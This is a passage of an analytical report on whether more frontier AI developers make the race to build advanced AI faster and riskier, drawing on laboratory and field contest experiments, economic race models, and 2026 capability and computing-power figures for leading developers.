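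More people spent close to nothing in the groups of nine, but others spent a great deal, and the two roughly cancelled out. Lim and colleagues explain the overspending by assuming that people choose partly at random. Someone who picks any amount from 0 to 1,200 at random spends 600 on average, so random choices raise spending, especially when the best amount is small.

People also seemed to learn less in larger groups. When participants in pairs changed their spending, 65% of the changes were towards the amount that would have earned the most in the previous round. In groups of nine, the share was 49%, about what guessing would produce.

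Lisa Anderson and Sarah Stafford found similar results for small groups in an earlier experiment, in which people made each choice only once. Figures in *Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) imply that people competing for a prize of 20 spent about 9.7 against one rival, 9.0 against three and 11.4 against four. Individual spending was clearly lower only against nine rivals, at 5.3.

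Morgan and colleagues' own experiment agrees better with the theory. They put 102 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of six for 50 rounds. Each round, a student could take a safe 10 points or enter a lottery contest. The prize was 50 points in some groups and 200 in others, and everyone could see how many people had entered. The free-entry formula predicts two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. In the second half of the experiment, the average numbers of entrants were 2.5 and 3.7.

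Effort started far above predictions, especially for the small prize, but fell with experience. The table shows approximate averages for the last ten rounds.

| Prize | Entrants | Predicted individual effort | Observed individual effort | Observed total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 12.5 | 17.6 | 35 |
| 50 | 3 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 44 |
| 50 | 4 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 36 |
| 200 | 3 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 133 |
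| 200 | 4 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 155 |
| 200 | 5 | 32.0 | 22.7 | 114 |

Here individual effort fell even faster than predicted as the number of contestants grew, and total effort was lower in the largest contests than in the middle-sized ones. This is weak evidence that a fifth contestant lowers total effort, because few rounds were that large and the students chose when to enter, so those who joined a crowded contest may have differed from those who stayed out.

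Earnings also differed from the free-entry prediction that students who entered would earn about as much as those who stayed out. Over the whole experiment, entrants earned about 10% more than those who stayed out when the prize was large and 5% less when it was small. Too few students entered the contest with the large prize, and too many entered the one with the small prize.

The two experiments probably disagree partly because Lim and colleagues' participants only ever saw one group size. Morgan and colleagues' students saw the number of entrants change from round to round, which may have prompted them to think about how it should affect their spending. They also had five times as many rounds to learn from. An AI company that sees a new rival arrive is more like Morgan and colleagues' students, although it can't learn by repeating the race 50 times.

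Sheremeta (2009), in *Contest Design*, ran several versions of the lottery contest with students at Purdue University. When four people competed for a prize of 120, each spent an average of 30.0, more than the predicted 22.5. When pairs competed for a prize of 60, each person spent an average of 19.7, more than the predicted 15. Each person therefore spent a smaller share of the prize in the larger group (25% against 33%), as the theory predicts.

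That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because everyone received 60 tokens to spend per round, which equaled the full value of the prize in pairs but only half its value in groups of four. When Sheremeta gave one group of 12 people 40 tokens each instead of 60, the overspending disappeared. Morgan and colleagues found a similar pattern across earlier experiments. The two studies in which people spent less than predicted had given them much less money than the prize was worth.

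In theory, a contestant's budget shouldn't matter unless it is too small to pay for the best level of effort. If companies behave like these students, a large fundraising round could make an AI company race harder even if the prize and the number of rivals stay the same.

### Software contests

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. In its regular competitions, several hundred programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into online rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. All the rooms in a division worked on the same problems, so researchers could compare how well people solved the same problem when they faced different numbers of rivals.

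*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 of these contests, covering 645 problems. With more competitors in a room, scores fell across the whole range. But the best score fell less than the rest, because each added competitor was also another attempt at the problem.

Extra competitors reduced effort but brought more attempts at a solution. These effects were similar in size, so the net effect depended on the problem. Some problems had a standard solution method. Others combined several areas of programming, such as network analysis and text processing, which made it harder to know in advance which approach would work. Extra competitors tended to lower the best score on the standard problems and raise it on the more uncertain ones, where competitors also discouraged each other less.

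This supports the argument for admitting more contestants when nobody knows which approach will work, but the evidence on uncertainty is indirect. Boudreau and colleagues measured uncertainty by the number of areas of programming a problem drew on, and problems that drew on more areas may also differ in other ways.

In a second study of TopCoder, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) examined who gets discouraged. They used data on 2,775 programmers in 755 contests with cash prizes, held between 2005 and 2007. Each room had between 15 and 20 competitors. TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random, and the size of a room depended mostly on how many people were left over when it divided the total into groups of up to 20, so a room's size and membership were both close to random.

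The study estimated what happened to scores when the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19:

- The least skilled programmers' scores didn't change detectably.
- Programmers of middling skill scored lower.
- The most skilled scored higher.

A model by Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela predicts this pattern. The weakest contestants have almost no chance of winning with or without another rival, so they have little reason to change their effort. Those in the middle already face close competition, and an extra rival makes their effort less likely to win them a prize. The best can usually win without working as hard as they could, so they can work harder when another rival threatens their lead. The favorite in the lottery contest with prize values of 200, 100 and 100 also raised its effort when the second rival arrived.

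More than 95% of the observations came from programmers below the skill level at which the response to extra rivals turned positive. The average response was therefore negative, and the evidence that the best programmers try harder rests on a small part of the data, though that part matters most for the highest effort. Looking only at the average, one could wrongly conclude that extra rivals reduce everyone's effort, when the most skilled may be trying harder.

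### Logo and fishing competitions

Strong rivals may have a different effect from numerous ones. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Daniel Gross (2020) studied commercial competitions in which designers submit logos and the customer rates them as they come in. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how much each new design differed from the designer's earlier ones. Designers were more likely to try something original instead of adjusting an earlier design when they faced some highly rated competition, but they tended to stop submitting when they faced a lot of it.

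These results fit the view that competition encourages risk-taking, because an original design is more of a gamble than a small improvement to one the customer already likes. They also show a limit to this effect, since designers can give up instead. But the study measured competition by the quality of rival designs, and many weak entries might not push designers to do either. The equivalent for an AI company would be a rival that releases a model as good as its own, not just one more developer.

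How people respond to more rivals can also depend on how common very good luck is. The laboratory experiment described earlier, from *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* by John List and three co-authors, supported this prediction.

They then ran a field experiment with recreational fishers, using biological models to estimate the likely distribution of luck. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti say the results from both settings strongly agree with the theory. Few field studies can test this prediction, because researchers can rarely separate a contestant's luck from their skill and effort. AI research has no equivalent of the biological models.

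### The N-effect

Adding rivals to a contest with a single prize lowers each contestant's chance of winning. Stephen Garcia and Avishalom Tor argued in 2009 that people try less hard against many rivals even when the share of winners stays the same. They called this the N-effect.

In one of Garcia and Tor's experiments, students took a short, easy quiz and were told that the fastest 20% would win $5. Those who believed they were competing in a group of 10 finished in about 29 seconds on average, while those who believed the group was 100 took about 33. Their explanation is that people in a large group compare themselves with others less and so feel less competitive. Garcia and Tor also found that average test scores were lower where more people took the test together, but places with crowded test halls may differ in other ways that affect scores.

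In 2010, Kanchan Mukherjee and Robin Hogarth offered the simpler explanation that group size changes people's chances even if the share of winners stays the same. Luck in who the rivals are matters more in a small group. Suppose the top 20% win, and a contestant is better than 70% of all potential rivals. In a group of 10, that contestant wins about 20% of the time, because the other nine may happen to be weak. In a group of 100, the chance is only about 1%.

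By contrast, a contestant who is better than 90% of potential rivals has a 77% chance of winning in the group of 10 and a nearly 100% chance in the group of 100. When only a fifth can win, most people are below the cut-off, so a larger group lowers most contestants' chances. Average effort could therefore fall even if people feel just as competitive.

Experiments that fix the share of winners at one half suggest that the effect of group size depends on ability. Andreoni and Brownback (2014), in *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size*, compared all-pay auctions with two bidders and one prize to auctions with 20 bidders and ten prizes. In the larger auctions, low-skilled participants made less effort and high-skilled participants made more. If large groups made everyone feel less competitive, that would not easily explain the increase among high-skilled participants.

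One of Sheremeta's comparisons also goes against a general N-effect. People spent an average of 19.7 when pairs competed for one prize of 60, and 21.6 when groups of four competed for two such prizes. Theory predicts an increase from 15 to 17.5. The observed increase was small, and a cautious statistical test detected it only in the second half of the rounds, but there was no sign that people tried less hard in the larger groups.

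The N-effect may still exist alongside these changes in people's chances. It would probably matter little in a race between a few AI companies, which know each other well and can easily compare themselves with every rival. Going from three companies to four is also very different from going from 10 students to 100.

### Experiments on AI races

Two experiments from 2026, both described earlier, used an idealised race with a choice between safe development and faster, unsafe development. For groups of three to five, Pham and colleagues report results from 180 races with two small OpenAI models:

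| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models made unsafe choices most often in groups of four, but the difference between the models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. The wording of the instructions also mattered more than group size. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of risk attitudes, telling a model to play as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

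Pham and colleagues call these results exploratory, partly because larger groups also had longer instructions and different payoffs. If everyone developed safely, each player earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five, not counting the final prize of 100. Safe development was therefore less rewarding in larger groups, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of having more rivals.

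Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment used people instead of AI models, but always in pairs. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In an otherwise level race, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict their choices.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated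 to lower the odds of another.

Players' positions also depended on their earlier choices. Unsafe development was faster, so cautious players were more likely to be behind, which makes it hard to tell how position itself affects behavior. An experiment that put some players behind at random, in groups of different sizes, would be a much better test of whether more rivals lead to less safety.

### How well these results apply to AI companies

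The laboratory contests with two to five people are closest to the AI race in the number of contestants, but their prizes were worth a few dollars. An AI company has far more at stake, and its analysts, directors and investors can question its spending. That might prevent some of the random overspending seen among students. But the students got closer to the predicted effort only after dozens of rounds, and a company may have to make its largest commitments before it has learned much about how its rivals respond.

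The software contests, like the AI race, involved skilled people doing difficult technical work, but they had many more contestants. Going from 17 competitors to 19 lowers the average chance of finishing first from 5.9% to 5.3%, whereas going from three companies to four lowers it from 33% to 25%. Adding a rival could therefore affect each contestant much more in the AI race. Programmers also had a fixed 75 minutes and could increase their effort only by concentrating harder, while a company can raise money, hire people and buy more chips.

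The finding that strong and weak contestants respond differently to the number of rivals is the most likely to carry over to AI companies, because it appears in both the software contests and the laboratory, and several models predict it. It isn't obvious which group a particular company belongs to. All the frontier developers are among the most capable in the world, but in these models a company's response depends on how it compares with the rivals it faces, so the third-best developer could respond like a programmer of middling skill.

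The AI models in Pham and colleagues' races are the least reliable stand-ins for companies, because their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the game and some models may not have understood it.

None of these experiments shows how companies treat risks to other people. In both AI race games, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and in the other contests, trying too hard mainly hurt the contestants themselves. A company whose haste mainly endangers the public could therefore take more risks than these players did.

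## Do more AI developers make the race faster and less safe?

In most economic models of the AI race, adding developers makes a catastrophe more likely, but it is less clear whether each developer also goes faster. Both effects depend largely on how much of the danger a developer takes into account when it chooses its speed, because going faster in these models raises the risk of disaster for its rivals as well as itself.

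### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

The earliest of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 teams don't care who wins.

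Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, cutting corners on safety helps a team little, because giving up all its safety gains it only one point.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. The lower safety does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

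s·e/μ = 1/n

chance of disaster = 1 − s = 1 − μ/(e·n)

If the capability range (μ) is at least the level of enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. With full enmity (e = 1) and a capability range of 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

Extra rivals reduce a team's expected loss from cutting corners here. A team with many rivals will probably lose the race, so it has little reason to care how safe its own AI would have been. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same, since the chance of winning rises by ε/μ whatever the number of teams.

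### When teams know how capable they are

The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. The equilibrium safety level is then

s = x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1)

A team with a capability of k or more takes every precaution. The most capable team always wins. Averaged over that team's possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is (k/μ)^n/(n + 1) if μ is at least k, and 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is less than k.

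The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 4. The last column covers teams that all know one another's capabilities.

| Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 33.9% | 44.0% |

In the middle column, five teams are slightly safer than two. The winner is more likely to cut corners with five teams (24%, compared with 14% for two), because the capability at which a team becomes fully safe rises from 1.5 to 3. But a winner that cuts corners in the larger field tends to be close to that level, and takes half as much risk on average as one in a field of two. This differs a little from Armstrong and colleagues' explanation, which is that only teams with low capability take risks and the winner of a larger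 field is less likely to be one of them.

The advantage is small and soon disappears. The risk is lowest with three or four teams, and with six it is already 6.4%.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to this gap divided by e, which is just low enough that the second team wouldn't gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Suppose e is 0.5 and the top two capabilities are 3.0 and 2.6. The leader's safety is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, so the risk is 20%. A newcomer with a capability of 2.0 changes nothing. One with 2.9 narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises the risk to 80%, while one with 3.5 takes the lead by 0.5 and reduces the risk to zero.

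A newcomer's effect depends on where it ranks, as in an all-pay auction. A newcomer drawn at random is more likely to narrow the gap than to widen it, so average risk rises with the number of teams.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. The AI arrives sooner, and a disaster is more likely if it is built.

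They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

A simple invented example shows how this can happen. Equal firms compete to build an AI that is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe. A disaster costs every firm 100, and its probability equals the share of resources that the winner spent on speed. The chance of winning follows Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 3, applied to spending on speed. In equilibrium each of n firms devotes a share of 3(n − 1)/(5n − 3) to speed:

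| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected value of the AI to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 14 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 53% | −6 |
| 5 | 55% | −9 |

With five firms, even the winner can expect to lose 9. But a firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster caused by the other four and can expect to lose 53, whereas a firm that stays has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect to lose 45. All five would prefer that nobody raced, but none gains by being the only one to leave. In UChicago Harris's account, Dziuda likewise says that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

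*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further.

In this 2025 paper, the shared catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way. It therefore cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy their AI, and even a much larger catastrophe would not deter them. It would not cancel out for a firm whose own haste adds to the danger it faces. In the example above, firms would spend less on speed if they had more to lose from a disaster.

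Each firm's resources make no difference in the example, but they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. There, giving every firm more resources always brings the AI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources can also make a disaster less likely, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make a disaster more likely.

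A newcomer's effect on the AI race therefore depends on where its resources come from. A company that hires its rivals' researchers and outbids them for scarce chips mostly redistributes existing resources, while one that pays for new data centers also adds to the total.

### Developers that count only part of the danger

Gan assumes that each newcomer brings its own computing power. Each of N developers chooses what share of it to devote to capability research, and its payoff is

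chance of no catastrophe × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

A developer reaches the end of the race in month T, wins the commercial prize Π with probability p, and keeps a stake B even if it loses. Here r is a monthly discount rate, not decisiveness. Instead, κ measures decisiveness, since each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + NB).

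Arriving a month earlier raises a developer's payoff by a proportion r, because it waits less. It also raises the chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N², which adds a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N to the payoff. Against this, going faster adds to the cumulative hazard, which is the total danger over the race and roughly equals the probability of catastrophe when it is small. If a month's delay by everyone would reduce this hazard by h, a month's delay by one developer reduces it by h/N. A developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

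h/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

h = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side of the last equation a hurdle. Developers accept another month of delay only if h is at least this high. If they could all agree on one research share, the hurdle would be just r, because nobody would gain a head start and they would take all the danger into account.

With r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and a prize three times as large as each developer's stake, the results are:

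| Developers | Hurdle per month | Share of computing for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth developer changes nothing, because safety research always takes 5% of computing power and the other 95% already goes to capability research. Under a common research share, developers facing the 0.25% hurdle would choose a share of only 0.06%. The race would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

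The prize explains most of the hurdle, but not why it rises so steeply with N. One developer's gain from arriving a month earlier hardly changes, at 2.5% with two developers, 2.75% with three and 2.66% with four. The hurdle rises mainly because each developer counts half the danger when there are two developers and only a quarter when there are four.

That follows from assuming that total hazard, at any given research share, does not depend on the number of developers. Each developer's AI therefore becomes less dangerous whenever another developer joins. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, not to estimate how much danger a real newcomer would add.

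The alternative is to fix the hazard that each developer creates. If it stays at its level in the three-developer race, the hurdle becomes

h = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This is 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fourth developer now makes the others slow down. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives research shares of about 34%, 50%, 43% and 34%. The chance of catastrophe still rises, from about 55% with two developers to 75% with three, 83% with four and 87% with five, because even when the others slow down, the newcomer adds more danger than they remove. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added developer, from one to five, in all the calibrated cases, but doesn't prove that it always would.

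None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18-month race and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of κ that makes three developers devote half their computing power to capability research, so only the rows for other numbers of developers are results of the model.

The results are also sensitive to κ. With three developers, halving κ lowers the research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%, slightly more than removing one developer does. If the race at the assumed full speed took 12 months instead of 18 and κ stayed the same, three developers would already be at the 95% limit, so a fourth couldn't make them go faster.

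### What developers can see of each other

The number of developers may matter less than whether they can see each other stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Going further raises a firm's profit but also the hazard, which ends once both have stopped. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point.

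The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped at the same point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too, so neither has a reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any number of firms. The last firm still racing would stop at the ceiling, so the last two would also stop there, and so on.

More firms can raise the ceiling, however. In one of their examples, each firm's profit depends on its own technology and its share of the market. Two level firms keep going until the hazard reaches β + γ/2, where β measures how much better technology raises profit by itself and γ measures how strongly a lead raises market share. With n firms, the same calculation gives

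β + γ(n − 1)/n

A firm can take market share only from its rivals, who together hold (n − 1)/n of the market. With β = 0.3, γ = 1 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 per unit of time, the chance of disaster before the ceiling is 78% with two firms, 85% with three and 88% with four. Each added firm raises the chance by less than the one before. If getting ahead raised profit by the same percentage however many rivals there were, adding firms wouldn't change the ceiling.

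Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each active firm adds to the danger. The ceiling then depends on the hazard a lone firm would create, so the extra danger from more firms doesn't lower the ceiling.

Delays in seeing a rival stop can matter much more than an extra firm. In another example with two firms, both stop at once if they can see each other perfectly. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger until the rival finds out.

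Firms may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, every equilibrium leads to disaster if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 9%. More developers probably make this worse. If each of three rivals has an independent 50% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all three are willing is 12.5%. However, the 9% threshold applies to two firms, and nobody has calculated the equivalent for four.

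Faster news about a rival doesn't always help when trust is limited, because a firm may prefer to wait until it sees the rival stop, and neither will stop if both wait.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models two firms, and lets them pause and resume. Of the two main patterns, only racing can last when the hazard is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. Pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The paper doesn't cover races with more than two firms, but in those a developer would have more rivals whose hidden progress it had to worry about.

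These results seem to conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The results differ because those teams learn about capability and choose their safety only once, whereas the firms learn that a rival has stopped and can then stop too. Teams that learn they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners, so publishing test scores could intensify a race. Verifying a pause could help end a race, because it would let firms respond by pausing as well.

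### Why the models disagree about speed

In the lottery contest between equals, each contestant puts in less effort as rivals join, but in several of these models developers take more risk. The table shows how adding developers changes one developer's incentives.

| Model | Gain from going slightly faster | Cost of going slightly faster | What each developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | Falls | Stays the same | Tries less hard |
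| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | Stays the same | Falls | Takes more risk |
| Gan, danger divided among developers | Changes little | Falls | Speeds up |
| Gan, fixed danger per developer | Changes little | Stays the same | Speeds up, then slows down |

As more developers enter, each has less to lose from haste if it cares about the danger of its own AI only when it wins, or if each newcomer makes everyone else's AI less dangerous. It has just as much to lose if its haste hurts it whether it wins or loses, for example through lawsuits after an accident during testing. This last case seems more realistic for accidents that can happen before anyone has won. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption fits better for a disaster that only the winning AI could cause.

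The case that more developers increase the total danger is therefore stronger than the case that they make each developer go faster. When every developer creates its own danger, the total can rise even while each slows down. The main exception is the race in which teams know only their own capability, where the safety benefit of adding teams is small and limited to a few teams.

All these comparisons use developers that start out equal or draw their capabilities from the same range. A newcomer that starts well behind has less effect on the others. In Gan's model, a fourth developer set to arrive a year after three evenly matched rivals would have about a 12% chance of winning the prize. Each rival's gain from arriving a month earlier would fall only from 2.75% to 2.73%. If each developer poses a fixed danger, almost all the risk added by such a newcomer would come from its own AI.

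## How many developers are in the frontier AI race?

The frontier AI race has between two and about ten contestants, depending on how they are counted. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two most capable public models in November 2026. Eight companies had models within seven months of the best one that August, and five developers signed a White House safety agreement in September.

How many developers to count depends on the question. In an all-pay auction, only the top two contestants affect how hard anyone tries. If any developer's AI could cause a catastrophe, the developers who are behind matter too.

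### Who is close to the best model?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 1.2 points equals about one month of progress. The table applies this rate to the best model each company had released by the end of August in 2025 and 2026. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and the others are American.

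| Developer | Best score, August 2025 | Months behind | Best score, August 2026 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 4.8 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 0 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 8.1 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | 145.8 | 3.6 | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 4.5 | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 2.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 6.9 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 14.5 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

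Counting developers up to three months behind the frontier gives two contestants in August 2026. A six-month cut-off gives six, and a seven-month cut-off gives eight. The Chinese company Z.ai was nine months behind. The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, equivalent to almost two months, so a six-month cut-off can't reliably separate xAI from DeepSeek and Meta.

A strong release by the leader can reduce the number of contenders even if none drops out. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That was three points, or about two and a half months, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a later issue). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra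 at real work?*). Argon was then eight points, or almost seven months, behind.

That figure overstates Google's lag because Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend used to convert points into months. The lag is shorter when measured by dates, since the leaders first reached 166 around the start of September, about six weeks before Argon's public release.

Google has also released stronger models since. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 60 on a different index, against about 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and a higher score for Fable 5.2. That made Google the third-ranked company. Ten weeks earlier, in early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Google seventh on its index, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and the two leaders, so a count of only the top six companies would have left Google out.

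Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly a few months behind proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they take to match proprietary models' scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag is longer in some fields. In October, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

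The French company Mistral was much further back in April 2026, when its Medium 3.5 scored about the same as a model OpenAI had released 16 months earlier. Mistral released a larger model, Large 4, in October, which may have narrowed the gap.

Even the top-ranked model differs by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a broad test of professional work despite a weak result in software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

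### Who can afford the next generation?

A company may have a good model today but lack the computing power to build the next one. Counting companies by their computing power requires some way to give small ones less weight. Economists often use the effective number of contestants, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1/(s1² + s2² + … + sn²)

Four companies with 25% each have an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the squared shares sum to 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number is 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

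In a lottery contest, this number also determines how much contestants spend. Suppose every company values the prize at V but pays its own price c per unit of effort. If total effort is X and a company's share of it is s, one more unit raises the company's expected winnings by V(1 − s)/X. The company keeps adding effort until this equals c, so it spends c·s·X = V·s(1 − s). Adding up all the companies gives

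total spending = V·(1 − 1/effective number)

With an effective number of 4, companies together spend 75% of the prize's value, and with 1.9 they spend 48%. The formula uses each company's share of the effort in the race, so computing power used for research is a better measure than money, which buys more for some companies than for others.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. For countries, the calculation is

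0.72² + 0.10² = 0.5184 + 0.0100 = 0.5284, and 1/0.5284 = 1.9

This treats the remaining 18% as spread thinly over many countries. If one country had all of it, the effective number would be 1.8.

The country totals aren't broken down by developer, so the shares in this rough example are invented. Suppose five American developers split the American share equally, five Chinese developers split the Chinese share equally, and nobody else competes. Each American company then has 17.6% of the total and each Chinese company has 2.4%. The squares of these shares sum to 0.154 + 0.003 = 0.157, so the ten companies have an effective number of 6.4. In a lottery contest they would spend 84% of the prize, compared with 80% for five equal American companies alone. If two of the American companies each had twice as much computing power as each of the other three, the effective number would fall to 5.7.

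The location of chips only roughly indicates who uses them, because developers often rent computing power from other companies and can rent it abroad. Much computing power also goes to serving customers. Shares of total capacity can change quickly. The capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, a company that has 20% today and buys nothing more will have 8% in a year.

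Which developers count as being in the race depends on whether they are judged by their resources or by the capability of their models. Moonshot was three months behind the leader in December, but it depends on China, which has a tenth of the computing power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that China is also more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. Trade data suggest that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, so import figures may understate China's share of computing power. Nvidia, by contrast, makes the chips that other developers need, but its best model in June 2026 was about 16 months behind the leader.

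### Whom do governments and forecasters count?

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

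This list has five developers, leaving out Nvidia, which mainly supplies the contestants. It doesn't include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese company. Microsoft did sign an agreement in May, along with Google and xAI, to let American officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But signing may be better evidence of a company's relations with the government than of its place in the race.

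Forecasters often assume fewer developers. The AI Futures Project's worked example has three leading companies, and Gan's model also has three. But both numbers are assumptions, so their agreement isn't evidence that the race has three contestants.

For questions about conduct, a better test of whether a company is in the race is whether its actions make other companies change their plans. In June 2025, Meta's best model was about a year behind the leader, but Meta met this test because OpenAI adjusted its pay in response to Meta's job offers. A company with money and a credible plan to catch up can be a contestant before it has a competitive model.

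### Are the contestants companies or countries?

If ten equal companies compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest, they spend 90 in total. If they compete as two countries that each act as a single contestant, they spend 50. Treating the race as one between the United States and China therefore implies much less effort than treating it as one between companies, unless the prize is worth more to a country.

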